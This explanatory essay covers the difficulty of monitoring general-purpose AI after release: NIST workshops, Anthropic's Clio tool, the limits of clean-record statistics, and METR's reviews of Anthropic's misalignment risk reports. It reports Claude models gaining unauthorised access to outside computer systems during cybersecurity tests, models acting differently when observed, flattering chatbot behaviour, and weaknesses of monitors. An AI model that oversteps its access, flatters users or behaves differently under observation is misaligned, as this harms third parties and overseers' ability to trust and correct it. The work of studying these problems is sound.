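Ground truth is even scarcer for general-purpose AI than in medicine or lending. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but there is no correct wedding speech to compare a draft against. Paying experts to judge a sample helps less than with a single-purpose system, because the sample has to cover so many uses. Suppose a developer pays for 10,000 checks a month and people use the model in 2,000 equally common ways. Each use gets five checks, too few to tell a 10% error rate from a 30% one. The developer could check the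 most dangerous uses more often, but would first have to identify them.

The developer also can't see the outcomes of conversations. If somebody asks whether a chest pain is serious, the developer's records end with the last message and don't show whether the person went to hospital.

### What practitioners told NIST

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked practitioners about such problems in three online workshops. Rao and colleagues held one with federal agencies, one with outside specialists and a larger one with NIST's AI Consortium. More than 200 people attended. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and attendees' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the comments by theme, and attendees criticised a draft of the categories. NIST published the result in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4.

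| Category | Question | One of the gaps or barriers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Good data sets with known answers are missing |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Researchers know little about how people and AI systems influence each other |
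| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour by a model is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Few organisations track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Nobody has agreed metrics for benefits to people |

Checking whether a system works as intended requires knowing whose intention counts, which may be unclear with a general-purpose model. A company might build a homework tutor on such a model to give hints, while pupils use it to get finished essays. The model's developer could regard those essays as a success because the model did what the user asked.

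People at the workshops were still asking how to define a large-scale impact. Rao and colleagues cite research that found little knowledge of how to build measures of well-being into an organisation's work. Their report covers only measurements of an AI system and the parts it interacts with directly, and excludes indicators of society and the wider economy. It is hard to see how anyone could measure human flourishing within those limits.

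The workshops are good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but not of how common each difficulty is. Rao and colleagues did not test any monitoring methods. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and they think this could mean that researchers have underexplored the subject.

### How Clio analyses conversations

Chatbot developers do have one very large source of evidence, the conversations themselves. Staff can't read them all, since users send millions of messages a day, and many of the messages are private. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built so that its own model, Claude, could do most of the reading. An analyst supplies a sample of conversations, and Clio processes them in five steps:

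1. Claude answers questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Ordinary software records simpler facts, such as the number of turns.
2. Another model turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then groups the conversations. It starts with a set of central points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
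3. Claude looks at examples from each group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
4. Clio arranges the groups, of which there may be thousands, into a hierarchy. A group about writing dark comedy might go under a general heading for writing help.
5. The analyst explores the groups on a map, and can colour them by facts such as how often Claude refused a request.

A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a sample of a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, more than 10% were about web and mobile app development. Smaller groups of people used Claude to interpret their dreams or run fantasy role-playing games.

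To test the sorting, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier, because people change the subject and use sarcasm, which Tamkin and colleagues say Claude can miss.

Clio also discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and Claude checks the finished summaries for private details. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final summaries. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee privacy mathematically. Testing on ordinary conversations also doesn't show whether Clio can withstand a determined attacker. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how such an attacker might extract private information from Clio's output.

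Clio is useful for reviewing whether a system's objectives are still right because analysts don't have to know in advance what to look for. If customers started asking a delivery chatbot about their debts, Clio would show a new group of conversations even if nobody had written a test for it. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Staff used Clio to look for harms they had not foreseen, then refined their safety measures and took action against some accounts.

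Clio can also reveal abuse that is invisible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but Anthropic investigated and found that the accounts were working together. For safety investigations like this, the company turns off the minimum group size and the privacy check on summaries, because these protections for ordinary users would also hide small groups of abusers. It also lets a few authorised employees trace results to accounts.

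Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's *safety classifiers*, the software that flags harmful conversations. They had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers flagged. The two were fairly well correlated (r = 0.71), and the disagreements pointed to possible classifier errors. The classifiers had flagged harmless statistics about Dungeons & Dragons monsters, but only 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Because the comparison treated Claude's ratings as the ground truth, it could not reveal a harm that both Claude and the classifiers missed.

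### What conversations leave out

Clio analyses what users type but, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, cannot show what those users do afterwards. If conversations about chest pain increased, Anthropic could infer that people were relying on Claude for medical advice. It could not tell whether they got to hospital sooner than they would have without Claude, because the conversations don't show when they arrived or when they would have arrived otherwise. Users' thanks are weak evidence that Claude helped, since people also liked the flattering version of ChatGPT.

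Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on AI at work, and has also started interviewing people about how they use AI. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (2025) describes interviews that an AI system conducted with 1,250 professionals. About two-thirds said AI mainly helped them with their work rather than doing it for them, while Anthropic's analysis of conversations put the share at roughly half. People may do more of the work themselves after a chat ends, or they may exaggerate their own part in it, and it's impossible to tell which from the conversations alone.

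Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI tried to measure how ChatGPT affects users' lives. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups of about 109 people. Each group combined one format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

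People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, whichever group they were in. But the researchers did not randomise how much people used it, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The randomised comparisons are better evidence of cause and effect. In those, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent. A developer would have to decide how to weigh those two results to judge which kind of conversation was better.

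Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so it can't show whether chatbots make people lonelier than they would otherwise be. Testing that would require a group that didn't use one, and probably much more than four weeks. The study still shows that developers need to supplement their conversation logs with random assignment and questions about the rest of people's lives.

### Nobody sees the whole system

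Several organisations usually stand between a model and the people it affects. Suppose a hospital buys software that writes up doctors' notes, from a company that built it on another firm's model:

| | Probably sees | Probably does not see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Test results, and whatever traffic its contracts let it inspect | What doctors do with the notes |
| Software company | Its instructions to the model, and error logs | How the developer trained the model, and what happens to patients |
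| Hospital | Doctors' corrections, complaints and patients' health | Changes to the model, and problems at other hospitals |
| Patient | Whether the treatment helped | The mistake in the note that led to the treatment |

If a new version of the model starts leaving out allergies, only the developer knows what changed and only the hospital knows that patients are having reactions. They may not be free to share this information. According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, activity logs can contain personal data that a company may not legally share without consent, and developers promise business customers privacy. The published results of Tamkin and colleagues exclude business customers. Employees also use chatbots through personal accounts at work, so an employer may not know which systems to monitor.

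Better contracts would help. The hospital could agree to report errors by type, without patients' names, and the developer could agree to announce every change to the model. Somebody also has to receive the reports, and people at the NIST workshops said it was still unclear where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

*Open-weight* models are even harder to monitor. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can download a model, alter it and run it on their own computers. The developer receives no logs and cannot withdraw a faulty version the way OpenAI withdrew its flattering update. One workshop attendee warned that people can retrain such models to produce child sexual abuse material and that many organisations don't monitor for this. However, outside researchers can examine an open-weight model's internal workings, which developers of closed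 models rarely allow.

### Small harms to many people

A harm can be large in total but impossible to recognize in any single case. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, 5% of them would become seriously depressed in a given year without it, and using it raises that to 5.1%. The chatbot would cause 100,000 additional cases a year. But for each of these, there would be 50 cases that would have happened anyway, and neither the users nor their doctors could tell which cases the chatbot caused.

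Incident reports would help little here, because there is no distinct incident to report. A randomised trial would need about 750,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in depression rates. Few researchers could recruit that many, but a large developer could easily vary a feature among that many users. The developer would then have to find out who became depressed, either by asking users or, with their consent, by linking its data to their medical records. Many would refuse, and those who agreed might not be typical.

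The benefits can be spread just as thinly. If a chatbot lowered the rate from 5% to 4.9%, it would prevent 100,000 cases, and its developer would find that equally hard to prove.

### Frequent updates and commercial pressure

Developers replace their models often, sometimes before anyone can learn how well the old ones worked. The CUSUM in the earlier example took about 13 weeks to detect a rise in errors. If a supplier replaces the model every eight weeks, the faulty version will often be gone before the alarm. Operators then have to find out whether its replacement has the same fault. They can do this faster by running each new version on a fixed set of test cases, but the set will become outdated as people find new uses for the model.

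Monitoring also competes with other work for money. Attendees at the NIST workshops said that customers may not want to pay for monitoring and that companies have little incentive to report incidents. Publishing data can expose a company to lawsuits or reveal trade secrets. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers may have to accept slightly weaker or more expensive models to keep being able to monitor what they do, a tradeoff known as a "monitorability tax". A company that accepts this tradeoff could lose customers to one that doesn't.

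Attendees also mentioned the *streetlight effect*, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. A chatbot company has plenty of data on clicks, ratings and conversation length, but hardly any on whether its users are better off. It can monitor all three measures thoroughly and still learn little about whether the chatbot helps its users.

### The limit on rare events

Some failures are so harmful that even a very low rate matters. Suppose a model has run n times without a particular failure. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is given by

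(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

An operator who checks n uses and finds no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million checked uses without a failure. If a person spent ten minutes on each check, that would take 500,000 hours, or nearly 300 years of full-time work. A service with a billion uses a day could still fail 1,000 times a day at that rate.

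*CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. With that minimum, the 5,000 conversations in Clio's privacy test would form at most 100 groups, each with one summary. By the same formula, finding no leak in 100 summaries shows only that the leak rate is probably below 3%.

The formula also assumes that checkers notice every failure. If software does the checking and catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. The limit can't be calculated unless the share it catches is known. The formula assumes that uses are independent, too. Suppose 30,000 people supply 100 uses each, and a failure affects either all of a person's uses or none of them. The three million uses are then only as informative as 30,000 independent ones, and the limit rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being observed.

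Anthropic's searches for security incidents illustrate several of these problems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, then later found a fourth in relevant transcripts that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

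The rate of four incidents in 481 million transcripts, about one in 120 million, understates how often Claude breaks into a real system when it has the chance. All four happened in one partner's tests, where Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Most of the other transcripts probably gave Claude no similar opportunity, so the rate should be calculated over far fewer than 481 million.

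A clean record is little evidence against new harms, because it applies only to the conditions in which people collected it. Three million safe conversations with a model that can only write text are little evidence of what it will do once it can spend money. Attackers also search for requests that cause failures, rather than choosing requests at random. If one request in a billion makes a model reveal something dangerous, an attacker who finds that request can use it every time. Finally, people can't count kinds of failure they haven't thought to look for.

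Even a perfect count of failures records irreversible harm too late to prevent it. Suppose people will use a model a billion times and want the chance of even one catastrophe to be below 1%. The catastrophe rate then has to be below about one in 100 billion uses. Showing this from a clean record would take 300 billion uses without a catastrophe, 300 times as many as the planned billion. The ratio is the same for any number of future uses, so nobody can show that a catastrophe is this unlikely just by using a system and waiting. They need other evidence, such as tests of whether the model could cause the catastrophe and whether safeguards would stop it.

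### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) tries to make a case of this kind. It considers whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, which means pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. Its argument has eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also lists weaknesses in the argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, or that their abilities change suddenly as they get larger.

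METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or how it trains its models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

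Three people carried out this fairly brief review, relying entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but the reviewers say the company removed nothing and none of their conclusions changed. The review is informed judgement rather than measurement, but it is useful evidence of what current monitoring can support. If the risk is low mainly because models aren't yet capable of much harm, the reassurance gets weaker with each more capable model, even if the monitors never find anything wrong.

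METR had reached a similar verdict on a section of an earlier risk report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

### Staged release, early warnings and outside access

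One response to these problems is to release a model gradually. Suppose a fault harms one user in 10,000 and takes a week to notice. If ten million people get the model at once, the fault will harm about 1,000 of them before anyone notices. If only 50,000 people get it first, the fault will harm about five. However, a harm that affects one user in a million would have only about a 5% chance of appearing among those 50,000, and harms that take years to develop would not appear. Gradual release therefore works best for faults that are fairly common and quick to appear. A developer can also try out an open-weight model on its own servers first, but once it publishes the weights, it can't go back to limiting who has access.

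Another reply is to watch for early warnings instead of waiting for harm. Before a model can do serious damage, it usually has to acquire certain abilities, and developers can test for those. They can also decide in advance which test results will trigger stronger safeguards. This avoids having to count catastrophes, but people have to agree on when a model has reached the threshold.

Developers and outside reviewers don't always agree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for this risk since its previous risk report. As with any revised objective, it should publish its results under both the old and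 new versions.

Outsiders can help settle such disagreements if they can see the data. For the November review, Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive other non-public data, far more than the October reviewers had. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents they use internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

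Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and a bank supervisor because a supervisor has legal powers, while METR has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it and could take away. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

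Outsiders lack the power to stop anything, and only a law or a binding contract could give it to them, but they can still be useful. METR published its criticisms in October although Anthropic could have vetoed them, and readers now know more about the company's monitoring than its own report had told them. It is harder to predict whether Anthropic would allow a review that threatened a major product.

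Amodei wants the evaluators to verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess whether models are aligned. This work would mostly check whether existing objectives are being met. To find out whether people are better off for using Claude, outside researchers would need a different kind of access, including permission to run long randomised trials with users who consent.
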